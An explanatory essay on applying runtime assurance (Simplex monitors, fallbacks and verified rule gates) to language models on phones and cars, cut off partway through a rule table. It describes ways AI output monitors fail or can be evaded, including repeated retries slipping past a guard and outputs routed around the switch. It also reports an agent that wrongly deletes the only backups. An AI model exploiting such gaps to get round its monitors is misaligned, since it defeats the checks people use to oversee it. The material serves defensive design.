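# Runtime assurance for language models on devices with little computing power

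## The Simplex pattern and language models that run on a device

Runtime assurance is a way to use a component that nobody can verify. Verifying a component means showing, by proof or by testing to a recognised standard, that it meets its specification in every situation its designers allowed for. In runtime assurance, a second, much simpler component monitors the first while it runs and overrides it when it is about to take the system past a safety limit. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the original design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s for industrial control and radar. Aircraft engineers later turned the idea into an industry standard.

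Language models seem to be natural candidates for the Simplex pattern, because they are capable but nobody knows how to prove that one will never produce a dangerous sentence or a wrong command. They also now run outside data centres. Google (2026) counted over 140 million devices on which its small model Gemini Nano is available. On a phone or in a car, the monitor has to share the model's memory, chip and power supply. It is an open question how much of Simplex still works on such small hardware, and for a system that produces sentences instead of controlling valves and rudders.

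### The problem Simplex solved

The early work addressed factory managers' fear of changing their control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a production process and demonstrated the gain on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the new software, which was probably better but which nobody could show was safe. The technician who had written the existing control programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

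The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, because every copy has the same error. It also leads to what Sha and his co-authors called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

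Sha and colleagues solved this by letting the versions differ, so that a simple old controller can back up a sophisticated new one, much as an oxygen mask keeps passengers alive when a cabin loses pressure. In their design, a trusted "safety unit" holds the simple controller, and the new software can reach the outside world only through that unit. This no-bypass rule matters as much for a language model that can operate tools. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and invited audiences to put any bugs they liked into the control software while it ran. The new software could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. They did not report counts of trials or failures.

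In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the Simplex design to a real plasma process in semiconductor manufacturing so that engineers could replace control software without shutting the process down.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot. They let the fast program rearrange the items through a small verified program that stops it from adding, deleting or altering any. When the fast program finishes, a verified check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is usually fast and always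 correct, whatever the fast program does.

Sorting is an easy case because recognising a correct answer takes little computation. With a command to an aircraft's control surfaces, often nobody can tell in the moment whether it was the right one. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, which checks whether the command would leave the aircraft in a condition that the simple controller can handle. The system rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts all others.

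### One control cycle

A Simplex system repeats a short loop many times a second. Sensors measure the state of the plant, which is the machine being controlled. The main controller, which is capable but unverified, proposes a command. The monitor works out whether the plant would stay recoverable if the command went through. If so, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the switch passes on a command from the verified controller, which keeps the plant steady until the monitor returns control to the main controller.

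Nearly all the difficulty is in determining which states are recoverable. The monitor cannot wait until the plant reaches its limit. In slides that share the title of Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo compares this to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. The monitor has to hand over control while the verified controller can still keep the plant safe, so the threshold at which it intervenes sits inside the real limit. For many control systems, engineers can calculate this threshold by finding a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives every state an energy-like number that the verified controller can only lower. All states below a given number form an ellipsoid, and a plant that starts inside it stays inside it under the verified controller. The largest such ellipsoid that fits within the safety limits is the region where the main controller may stay in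 control.

A simpler case shows what the margin consists of. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, analyse a drone that follows another drone and must never come closer than a distance *D*. An unverified controller flies it, and the verified fallback brakes. Say the follower can close in at up to *v* metres per second, brakes at *A*, and the monitor checks the gap every *τ* seconds. By elementary mechanics, the monitor must step in while the gap is still larger than

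*D* + *vτ* + *v*²/(2*A*).

The middle term is the distance travelled between two checks, and the last is the braking distance. At 10 metres per second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, a monitor that checks ten times a second needs 11 metres on top of *D*. One that checks once a second needs 20. A slow monitor can still be safe, but it has to intervene earlier and more often. Slagel and colleagues treated the unverified controller as a black box, assuming only a bound on its speed, and found while constructing their proof that they also had to cap the time between checks.

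Sha cites the Boeing 777 passenger aircraft as an existing example of this sort of arrangement. Its normal flight control software was new and complex when the aircraft was designed, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which have over 25 years of service. When the new software is in control, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the old laws can manage.

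### The names in the aircraft standard

ASTM International, a standards body, published a general version of the design for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021 as F3269-21. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, trace the design directly to Seto and Sha. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the system into an unassured complex function and four parts that must meet the level of rigour the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

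| Name in ASTM's standard | What it does | Plain name, with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work; nobody has assured it to aviation standards | Main model |
| Input manager | Cleans and cross-checks incoming data before the other assured parts rely on it | Input checks, counted as part of the monitor |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects whose output to use | Monitor |
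| RTA switch | Passes on the one output that the monitor selected | Switch |
| Recovery function | Produces output meant to keep the whole system in a safe state | Fallback |

Designers can build the input manager into the monitor, since Nagarajan and colleagues note that other components may do its job. ASTM defines a safe state as a condition in which the larger system is within acceptable limits. Designers have to set those limits in advance. The promise of safety holds only within the system's coverage, which is the set of situations for which both a working monitor and a working fallback exist.

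An autopilot's designer can have the monitor check either the complex function's output or the aircraft's resulting behavior, because an aircraft that starts to drift can still return to its course. A language model's monitor mostly has to check text and actions before the release point, the moment after which nobody can withhold them, because a sentence can't be taken back once the loudspeaker has played it.

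The Simplex architecture can be used outside aviation. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, described it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Researchers have since used neural networks as the main controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports tests on a rotating pendulum and a small rover. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that contain language models. Their paper is a research agenda, however, and the system under control is still a machine with a position and a speed. This work is decent evidence that the main component can be a neural network, but much weaker evidence about systems whose output is text.

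### How a language model runs on a small device

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 60 tokens takes about 60 runs.

The model itself is mostly a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters, which training has fixed. In an ordinary "dense" model every run uses all of them. They are far too many to fit in the processor's own small memory, so the chip has to fetch them from main memory again for each new token. The arithmetic on each weight is trivial by comparison, and the processor spends much of its time waiting. This gives a rough ceiling:

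tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights.

Bandwidth here is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second. A faster processor does little to speed up generation if the memory stays the same, while shrinking the weights speeds it up immediately.

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Three billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits each and 1.5 GB at 4 bits. This loses some quality, but usually less than switching to a smaller model would. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, compared a model of 1.7 billion parameters at 3 bits with one of 360 million at 16 bits. The files were similar in size (860 and 724 MB), but the 1.7-billion-parameter model predicted text clearly better. Apple (2025) used 2 bits for the iPhone's model and trained it to tolerate the rounding.

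A language model can read many tokens of the prompt (the user's request, any instructions and the earlier conversation) with one fetch of the weights, because all of those tokens exist from the start. The speed of the arithmetic therefore matters more than it does when the model generates text. Reading still takes time on a phone. Shekar and colleagues, whose company makes software for choosing on-device models, tested a model of 0.8 billion parameters on one phone with 8 GB of memory. It read 60 to 74 tokens a second, so the first word took about 18 seconds to appear after a prompt of 1,200 tokens. A long conversation also slows generation, because the model has to consult a cache of intermediate results from the text so far for every new token. At 1,200 tokens of context, the model generated text at 82% of its short-prompt speed. Any second language model that checks the first one's text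 would have to do its own reading on the same chip.

Heat makes these speeds unstable. Phones have little room to shed heat, and the chip slows down as it warms. With identical settings and prompts, the phone generated 26.0 tokens a second at the start of one series of tests and 15.4 midway through, though the battery was only about two degrees warmer. The tests covered one phone and a small set of models, so the exact numbers won't apply elsewhere, but other phones should also slow down as they warm. A designer who measures a monitor's speed only on a cool device will overestimate how fast it runs on a warm one.

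The model also shares memory with other apps. On the same phone, between 2.7 and 2.9 GB remained free with other apps open. A model of 2.6 billion parameters needed about 2.5 GB including its cache, but the software reserved 450 MB for the system and so did not load the model. This caution follows an early experiment in which Shekar and colleagues permanently damaged another 8 GB phone by running a model of 7 billion parameters on it.

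People put up with these drawbacks because a local model works offline, such as in a tunnel or on a plane, and because their words stay on the device. Runtime assurance that must also work offline cannot rely on a larger model on a server to check the output, so the monitor and the fallback must both fit on the device.

### Models now in use

In June 2026 Apple announced two models for its devices. AFM 3 Core is a dense model with 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced, for the most capable hardware, has 20 billion, which would normally be too many for a phone. Apple keeps all of them in flash storage and loads only some into main memory, so between 1 and 4 billion are active at a time. Flash is too slow to swap parameters for every token, so the system chooses which ones to load when it reads the prompt and changes them only occasionally after that.

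On Android the equivalent is Gemini Nano 4. Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* names two openly released models as its foundation, E2B for speed and E4B for harder tasks. Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) lists E2B as effectively 2 billion parameters and 4.2 GB, and E4B as effectively 4 billion and 5.9 GB. According to Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026), by late August 2026 Google listed seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4, all new Pixels and Samsung foldables. Most of the 140 million devices with some version of Gemini Nano therefore run an older one.

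### An invented example: the car assistant

Consider a fictional example, with round numbers, of a car voice assistant that works without a network. The assistant's main model has 3 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, about 1.5 GB, and generates 20 tokens a second, so a 60-token answer takes three seconds. At that speed, the device must fetch roughly 30 GB of weights every second, about twice as much as the phone in Shekar and colleagues' tests, which ran a 661 MB model at 21 tokens a second.

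The assistant can answer questions, set the climate, change the route and send messages. Answers are free text, which the car reads aloud. For the other three tasks, the main model writes a short command in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out.

Suppose the driver says she is cold. The main model takes three quarters of a second to generate a command, perhaps 15 tokens long, to set the cabin to 23 degrees. The monitor checks that the number is within the permitted range of 16 to 28, and the switch passes the command to the climate system. If the model had written 230, the monitor would have flagged it, and the fallback would have left the temperature alone and played a recorded apology. This is Simplex almost unchanged. Then she asks whether she can take a second antihistamine before the drive home. Her question goes through the same loop, but the monitor has no number to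 check against a range.

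## What the safety guarantee depends on, and how text differs from physical control

The temperature command and the antihistamine question pass through the same monitor and the same switch, but only the temperature command gets anything like the protection that Simplex gives a machine. The loop by itself guarantees nothing. The guarantee rests on five conditions that designers have to establish before the system runs:

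1. There is a defined safe set: for any state of the system, designers can say whether it counts as safe.
2. There is a model of how the system evolves, so that designers can work out, or at least bound, what a command will lead to.
3. The monitor hands over early enough for recovery, allowing for the delay between checks.
4. The fallback keeps the system safe from every point at which the monitor might hand over.
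5. The main component has no way around the switch.

### A braking car that meets the conditions

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA worked through a small example in PVS, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A car starts from rest and drives towards a wall at position *W*, and it must always stay at least *D* away from the wall. The unverified controller may accelerate at any rate up to *A*, and the fallback controller brakes at *A*.

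The safe set contains every position up to *W* − *D*, and the model uses basic mechanics. For the handover, the proof uses a region in which the car has covered at most half the permitted distance and travels no faster than √(*A*(*W* − *D*)). Stopping from that speed takes exactly half the permitted distance. If the permitted distance is 100 metres and *A* is 4 metres per second squared, the top speed in this region is 20 metres per second. The car then needs 50 metres to stop and has at least 50 metres left.

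As with the drone that follows another drone, the time between checks means the monitor has to hand over control earlier. A monitor that checks every half second has to do so at 40.5 metres, because a car that has accelerated at full power from the start passes that point at 18 metres per second. Half a second later, it is at 50 metres and travelling at 20 metres per second.

The general rule that Slagel and colleagues proved in PVS breaks the argument into three smaller proofs. First, the system must start in a safe state where either the monitor's check passes or the fallback can take over. Second, while the unverified controller drives under monitoring, the car must stay in the safe set, and if the check fails, the car must be in the handover region. Third, from that region, the fallback must keep the car safe for as long as it runs. The no-bypass rule is built into the model, where the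 unverified controller can reach the wheels only through the check. As in the drone proof, that controller can remain a black box.

But the proof applies only to the equations, and a real car may not follow them. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes about 67 metres, so the car stops almost 17 metres inside the forbidden zone even though the proof is still correct.

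### No agreed boundary and no equation of motion

A formula over the words of one reply can't define the safe set for text, because whether a sentence does harm depends on its meaning and on who hears it. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, give the example of a support chatbot that suggests getting some rest and coming back to things tomorrow. This is reasonable advice for a tired student, but it could be a serious mistake when the user has just said that nobody would care if they disappeared. Harm can also build up over a conversation, as when a tutor makes a series of fair corrections that together discourage a pupil.

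Commands can have the same problem. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a software agent that has to free up disk space on a database. It finds a backup folder named "active", assumes the backups in it are still in progress, and deletes the only usable restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it. The paper proposes having a panel of different language models vote on each action, with a gate that refuses any action without enough signed votes. On 500 invented scenarios, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single model to 0.3% with the panel. Engineers can verify that the gate enforces the vote, but they can't guarantee that the models judged the action correctly. A panel is also impractical on a phone that has trouble holding one model.

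Some harms do have a formula. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by outcomes in the world instead of by the text. Its shopping agent fails if the cart costs more than the user's budget, so the budget minus the cart total plays the role of the distance to the wall. This works when the device can measure the outcome, but a car can't measure how its answer about antihistamines affected the driver.

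A model of how the system evolves is even harder to obtain. Ramnauth and colleagues write a conversation in the notation of control theory, where the next state depends on the current state, the model's action and some outside uncertainty, but they acknowledge that nobody knows this function precisely. Much of it depends on how the user reacts. Even within a single reply, *ProbGuard* (2026) points out that the same opening words can continue into a safe answer or an unsafe one. It therefore estimates the probability that the rest will be unsafe. This is useful for stopping early, but the estimate is learned and cannot support a proof.

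Pandya and colleagues trained a language model of 1 billion parameters, small enough for many phones, to judge whether a situation is still recoverable and to propose a way out. In a simulated driving task where the models received only written descriptions of the road, 18.8% of runs with this guard ended in failure, compared with 59.4% for GPT-5 on its minimal thinking setting, which was simply instructed to do the job. A version of the guard that was given the exact positions failed in 13.2% of runs.

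These results are good for so small a model, but they fall far short of the NASA proof. A guard trained only to predict whether the very next action would cause a crash gave its warning too late, even when the researchers paired it with a capable rescue policy. Their own guard overestimated how often its fallback would succeed. It recognised as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which the fallback would fail, whereas in the braking example that figure is 100% by construction. The training also needs a simulator that reliably reports what went wrong, which is plausible for roads and shopping carts but much less so for conversations about medicine.

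### Unreleased text as the recoverable region

Text is easier to control than a car in one respect. The system can discard a draft at any point before release without affecting anything outside it, whereas a moving car has momentum that limits how quickly a controller can correct it. Unreleased text is therefore a language model's closest equivalent to the region from which the verified controller can still recover.

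In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), the main model writes one claim at a time, roughly a sentence, and a guard model checks the text so far. If the guard rejects it, the system deletes the latest claim and tries again from the last accepted point. If it gets stuck, it alters the main model's stored intermediate results to steer it towards different wording. Kang and colleagues prove that, without this last step, the results follow the same distribution as if the model had written complete answers and the system had discarded every one the guard rejected. The proof assumes that an unsafe claim always makes the whole answer unsafe. Checking claim by claim wastes much less generated text than checking complete answers.

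They also derive an upper bound on the risk of an unsafe answer, which holds with high probability. But they define risk as one minus the guard model's own score for "safe". If the guard has never learned that some medicines make people drowsy, an answer recommending them before a drive can therefore count as low risk under the bound.

Deleting a claim can itself cause harm if the user has already heard part of the answer. Suppose the car's assistant has already said that a second tablet is fine for most adults, and the monitor wrongly deletes the next sentence, which says that nobody should drive afterwards. The first sentence was acceptable only because of the second. The proof in *C-SafeGen* covers bad claims that spoil good answers, but not good claims that depend on later ones. Holding back the whole answer until the monitor has checked it avoids this problem, but makes the user wait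 longer.

Silence is not always a safe state either, because it fails a user who needs help immediately. For most spoken answers, though, silence leaves the user no worse off than before she asked, which is an advantage over cars and aircraft. In the driving tests by Pandya and colleagues, a guard that simply stopped when it detected danger had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended there, whereas a real car would keep rolling.

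The quality of the fallback also determines how much the main model may do. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) make this point about mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, where the certified region of the verified controller limits how freely the unverified one can operate. They enlarge that region by switching among several verified controllers. A language model whose only fallback is a recorded apology has a small region of this kind, limited to situations where an apology is an adequate response.

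### What happens when the model may try again

*C-SafeGen* regenerates text after a rejection, and so do many other systems. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that this can quietly undo the monitor's error rate. Suppose a monitor tests each candidate separately and lets an unsafe one through with probability α. If every candidate is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* candidates gets through is

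1 − (1 − α)^*k*.

With α at 0.05, this probability is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. This applies even if the model isn't hostile, as long as it keeps producing varied candidates.

The risk from retrying depends heavily on whether the monitor's errors are independent. If the monitor is either right about every candidate or wrong about every candidate, retrying adds no risk. If its errors never overlap, the chance of a miss rises to *k*α, which reaches certainty at 20 tries. Tests in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) suggest that real guards fall somewhere in between. An attacker could submit up to 100 variants of each attack to a language model acting as guard. One version of the guard missed 37% of attacks in the ordinary test and took about 40 tries to pass 80%, whereas independent errors would have taken it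 there within four. Another version missed 2% in the ordinary test and was still at or below 7% after 100 tries, far less than the 87% expected from independent errors. So assuming independence looks too pessimistic for guards like these. But a designer can't count on the overlap, and the first guard was still nearly useless against an attacker who kept trying.

The harm from retrying also depends on how often the main model's drafts are unsafe. Suppose a guard misses 5% of unsafe drafts and never stops a safe one, and the system regenerates until a draft passes. If half the drafts are unsafe, about 5% of released answers are unsafe. If a manipulated prompt makes 99% of the drafts unsafe, 83% of released answers are unsafe. Per-draft testing is therefore weakest when the main model produces mostly unsafe drafts, which is the situation runtime assurance is meant to handle.

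### Checking a set instead of a draft

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the monitor compute the full set of admissible actions without relying on information from the main model about them. The main model can then propose any action, but the switch passes it on only if it belongs to the set. The set must contain no action that is unsafe in the system's actual state, a property they call setwise soundness.

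The guarantee holds for every model exactly when the set of actions the monitor permits contains no bad ones. If it contains even one, some model will propose it, by chance or by design. In the worst case, therefore, the probability that a bad proposal gets through equals the probability that the set contains a bad action, however often the model retries. The monitor can define the set with a rule instead of listing every action. If the rule is that the cabin temperature must be between 16 and 28 degrees, the monitor rejects a proposal of 230 degrees even if the model repeats it ten thousand times.

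For a whole run of decisions, Wan and colleagues bound the probability of a safety violation by

Γ + Σε + η.

The monitor's sensors rarely determine the exact state of the world and usually only narrow it to a range of possible states. Γ is the chance that the true state falls outside this range at some point during the run. Each ε is the chance, at one decision, that the monitor allows an action that is unsafe in at least one state in the range, and the sum runs over all decisions. η is the chance that the safety argument made at design time fails, for example because the fallback doesn't do what its designers proved it would.

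For example, in a run of 1,000 decisions with Γ at 0.001, η at 0.0005 and each ε at 0.00001, the total is 0.0115, of which 0.01 is the sum of the check's small errors. If the check is deterministic code that compares a proposal with fixed limits, and the code is correct, ε is zero and the total falls to 0.0015. This reduction is a strong argument for keeping learned components out of the final check wherever the limits allow it. Original Simplex is the special case with one candidate per step, a fully known state and a deterministic switch, which leaves only η.

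The bound doesn't depend on the main model, so the manufacturer can retrain or replace it, even in the middle of a run, without redoing the safety case, as long as the state estimate, the check and the fallback stay the same. A worse model will trigger the fallback more often but won't make the system less safe. This is probably Simplex's most valuable feature for phones and cars, because their makers ship new models far more often than anyone could repeat a certification.

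The safety guarantee is easy to lose by accident. If the monitor skips its check whenever the main model reports high confidence, a model that always reports high confidence is never checked. If the main model can sometimes reach the loudspeaker directly, the bound doesn't hold at those times. Wan and colleagues also assume a single gate, so a car assistant that both speaks and operates tools needs either one gate for both or a new analysis of how two gates interact.

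### One request from two different users

Setwise soundness doesn't help if the monitor can't identify the current state. For example, someone who asks the car for every address where it stopped last week might be filling in a mileage claim, or might be checking up on a partner who is afraid of them. The request is worded the same way in both cases, but answering it is fine in the first and dangerous in the second.

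Wan and colleagues prove a limit for any such pair:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here ᾱ is the chance that the monitor admits something unsafe when the harmful user is asking, and β is the chance that it withholds the answer from the harmless user. The term δ measures how much the monitor's evidence differs between the two situations, from 0 if it is the same in both to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart. The monitor's chance of admitting the answer can differ between the two users by at most δ, so if it is at most ᾱ for the harmful user, it is at most ᾱ + δ for the harmless one.

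With identical wording and no other evidence, δ is 0. A monitor that lets the harmful user through at most 5% of the time must then refuse the harmless user at least 95% of the time. Suppose the car can also check whose phone is connected, and this raises δ to 0.3. Even if the designers relax ᾱ to 0.1, the monitor must still refuse at least 60% of harmless requests. To keep both errors at 5%, δ would have to reach 0.9. A larger guard model doesn't change these limits, because they come from the evidence and not from how well the model interprets it. Asking the user why they want to know helps only if harmful and harmless users answer differently.

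Designers have three ways around the limit. They can rule out the dangerous case in advance, such as by not storing past stops. They can allow only output that is safe for both users, such as the total distance driven. Or they can use the fallback, which might direct the user to an account that only the owner can open.

The limit is strict in a way many companies wouldn't accept, because it compares the two users one at a time and ignores how common each is. If only one request in 10,000 comes from the harmful user, a company may decide to answer everyone and accept the average outcome. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that rules based on an accepted amount of risk permit this. But the system then no longer protects every user, and the frightened partner bears the harm.

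### Where the theorems apply

The safety guarantee assumes a map of the safe actions in every state and a certified fallback. Wan and colleagues say that they do not address how to produce the map. Nobody has such a map for open-ended text. It would have to include every acceptable sentence for every user in every situation, and someone would have to prove that the fallback suits all of those users and situations.

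A short list of tool calls can have both, as the climate command does, and its rules are simple enough to verify. But the map still has to include the relevant state. A setting of 28 degrees suits a driver in January but could harm a dog left in a parked car in July, so the permitted range should depend on whether the car is parked and who is inside. Zheng and colleagues warn that engineers can verify some properties at design time that a monitor can't observe while the system runs. The dog's presence is an example if the car has no sensor to detect it. Sending a message is a mixed case because a rule can check the recipient, but the message itself is free text.

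Ramnauth and colleagues think that guardrails for language models generally lack this foundation, because they usually have neither "certified operating regions" nor verified fallbacks with precise conditions for switching to them. Most guardrails detect violations, but detection alone doesn't keep a system inside a safe set. Their own framework puts an observer model over the main model. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools, but they don't claim a formal guarantee for it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that give advice in industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted model and an independent check from runtime assurance, but states that it doesn't inherit the guarantees.

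### What statistical bounds can add

Their criticism is fair, but it leaves out a weaker guarantee that text can have. Jawad and colleagues search for instructions that turn a general language model into a guard whose miss rate stays below a chosen target, with 90% confidence. They test each candidate set of instructions on labelled attacks that weren't used to write it, then compute the highest miss rate consistent with the result. If a single candidate misses nothing, 22 attacks are enough to support a target of 10%, but a target of 0.1% takes about 2,300.

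In every setting where the method certified a guard, the miss rate on fresh test data was at or below the target. But the targets were between 10% and 30%, and the strict ones made the guards block many harmless inputs. At the 10% target, on attacks hidden inside documents, one guard let through only 58% of harmless inputs and a stronger one 78%. Both guards run on servers. The certificate no longer holds if the mix of attacks, the users or the guard model changes, so a quantized copy of the guard for a phone would need its own certificate. It also covers only single attempts, not an attacker who keeps trying, although one certified guard held up well when tested against repeated attempts.

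Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out when such a certificate is possible. If a model's error rate is μ and the target error rate is α, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers, even with a perfect monitor that withholds only wrong ones. In one test of finding names in text, with a target of 10%, a 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% and had to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the size of the fictional car assistant, the error rate was 42% and the minimum was 35.6%. A small main model therefore needs its fallback more often, even with a perfect monitor.

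Kotte also ran 16 tests that applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, choosing tests where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. The system exceeded its target in 14 of them. A separate monitor that received the true answer after each case correctly certified none of the 16, but a phone has no source of true answers.

Statistical bounds may be the best guarantee available for free text, but they don't let a manufacturer freely replace the main model. Wan and colleagues' bound needs error rates that hold for every possible generator, and they note that calibrating on one system's normal behaviour doesn't provide such rates. A manufacturer that measures its monitor's miss rate on drafts from this year's model has to measure it again when it ships the next one, whereas the 16-to-28-degree rule can stay as it is.

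## Monitors made of rules that can be verified

The 16-to-28-degree rule is also small enough to test on every possible input. If the temperature arrives as a 16-bit number, there are 65,536 possible values, and a laptop can try them all in under a second. If the code passes, it will never let 230 through. But correct code can still fail to protect the dog in the parked car if the limit is wrong.

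Engineers use the word "verified" in two senses. It can mean they have proved that a monitor's code implements its rule exactly, which is feasible for a small program. It can also mean they have evidence that the rule covers the harm it is meant to detect, though they must still judge whether the rule is the right one.

### Correct code and correct rules

Most monitors have too many possible inputs to test one by one, so their designers write a proof and have a computer check it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate for compact models that call tools, the kind that now run on devices. The gate's designers wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and proved that the gate's admission procedure agrees with the policy's formal meaning.

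*Agenra* (2026), which presents another gate with a core verified in Lean, lists some failures that such a proof doesn't cover. If the policy lacks a rule, the gate can't enforce it. If an attacker changes an address in a trusted directory, the gate follows its lookup rule correctly, but the message goes to the wrong place.

Translating a rule from English into a formula can also lose part of its meaning. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a gate called Agent-C and tested it on simulated customer service. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The published formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card belongs to the customer. Other software in the shop may well catch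 a stranger's card, but a proof that the gate enforces the formula would not reveal the missing check.

*Tether* (2026) proves properties of the policy itself. A user states an invariant, such as that secret data never reaches the model, and a language model drafts a proof that the policy preserves it over action sequences of any length. Lean checks the draft, so a mistake by the language model can't produce a false certificate. If the invariant doesn't hold, the system looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it. These checks would catch many mistakes in long policies, which *Tether* calls tedious and error-prone to write, but somebody still has to think of the invariant.

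### Four kinds of rule

The simplest monitor is a list of forbidden phrases. Software merges the list into one search structure and reads the text once, character by character, so checking for 5,000 phrases takes hardly longer than checking for fifty. Because it matches only exact wording, a monitor with "double dose" on its list blocks the sensible advice "never take a double dose" but passes "one more of those allergy tablets won't hurt". It also won't work on Portuguese text unless someone has translated the list. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), a vision paper without experiments, calls this syntactic monitoring and distinguishes it from semantic monitoring, which enforces safety constraints specific to the task.

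An output grammar acts earlier, while the main model is still writing. Before each token, software works out which tokens could continue a valid command and sets the probability of all the others to zero. After "set cabin to", only digits remain possible, so the model can't produce a malformed command. The grammar must include a "no command" option, because otherwise the model would have to respond to a question about antihistamines with a valid climate setting. The grammar also runs inside the main model's software, which nobody has verified, so the monitor should parse the finished command again. Neither resulting check of the command's form can detect a valid command with the wrong value, such as "set cabin to 27" when the driver asked for 17.

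A permission table compares each value in a finished command with fixed limits and refuses any command it doesn't list. Cloud companies already sell this kind of check. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that checks every tool request against policies kept outside the agent's code. The gateway blocks everything by default, and each policy allows particular tools under stated conditions. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a rules engine for engineering simulations and space operations that also checks units, which matters because 20 degrees is comfortable in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit. A permission table can't catch a value that is allowed but wrong. If the driver wants Newport in Wales and the model picks Newport on the Isle of Wight, the table accepts the command because both are real places.

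Engineers write rules about the order of events, such as "no message is sent unless the user confirmed it after hearing it", in a notation called temporal logic. A compiler then turns the formula into a finite-state machine, which stores only its current state, one of a few. Each event either changes the state or leaves it the same, and some events are forbidden in some states. Long formulas can produce very large machines, so it is better to compile each rule separately. Five rules with four states each need five small lookups per event, while one machine that combined them could need 4⁵ = 1,024 states.

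All of this uses little computing power compared with a language model. The figures below are rough estimates for compiled code in the fictional car, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Kind of rule | Input | Output | Memory | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 5,000 phrases | Text, character by character | Match or no match | About 1 MB | Tens of microseconds per sentence |
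| Grammar with 200 positions | The command so far | Which tokens may come next | 2.5 MB | Under 0.1 milliseconds per token |
| Permission table for a few tools | A finished command and some sensor readings | Allow or refuse | Under 1 KB | A few microseconds |
| State machine with 20 transitions | One event | Allow or refuse, and the next state | Under 100 bytes, plus any stored message | Under a microsecond |

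The grammar is the largest because it stores one bit per token for each position, or 12.5 KB. The main model occupies 1.5 GB and takes 50 milliseconds to generate a token.

Published evaluation times are longer than these estimates, though still short. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports that evaluating a rule's conditions takes 1.11 milliseconds for household robots and 2.83 milliseconds for agents that run code. Few other papers give comparable numbers. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no overhead figures for five of six runtime systems.

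Using a general-purpose logic solver can add substantial delay. Agent-C calls one during generation, with a time limit of two minutes, and its average task with a 32-billion-parameter model took 480 seconds, against 333 without a gate. In *VIGIL* (2026), a solver decides in 0.27 seconds, but a language model first has to translate the written rules, which brings the total to 4.38 seconds unless the system has stored an earlier translation. *Soteria* (2026) evaluates its rules directly on the recorded actions, without a solver, and reports negligible overhead per check. For a phone or a car, it makes sense to translate the rules and run any solver at the factory, and ship only the finished tables.

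### A rule set for the car assistant

The car assistant's three tools need four commands because messaging needs separate commands for drafting and sending. The monitor blocks every command that is not in this table.

| Command | Form | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Set cabin | One whole number, in degrees Celsius | From 16 to 28; someone is in the driver's seat |
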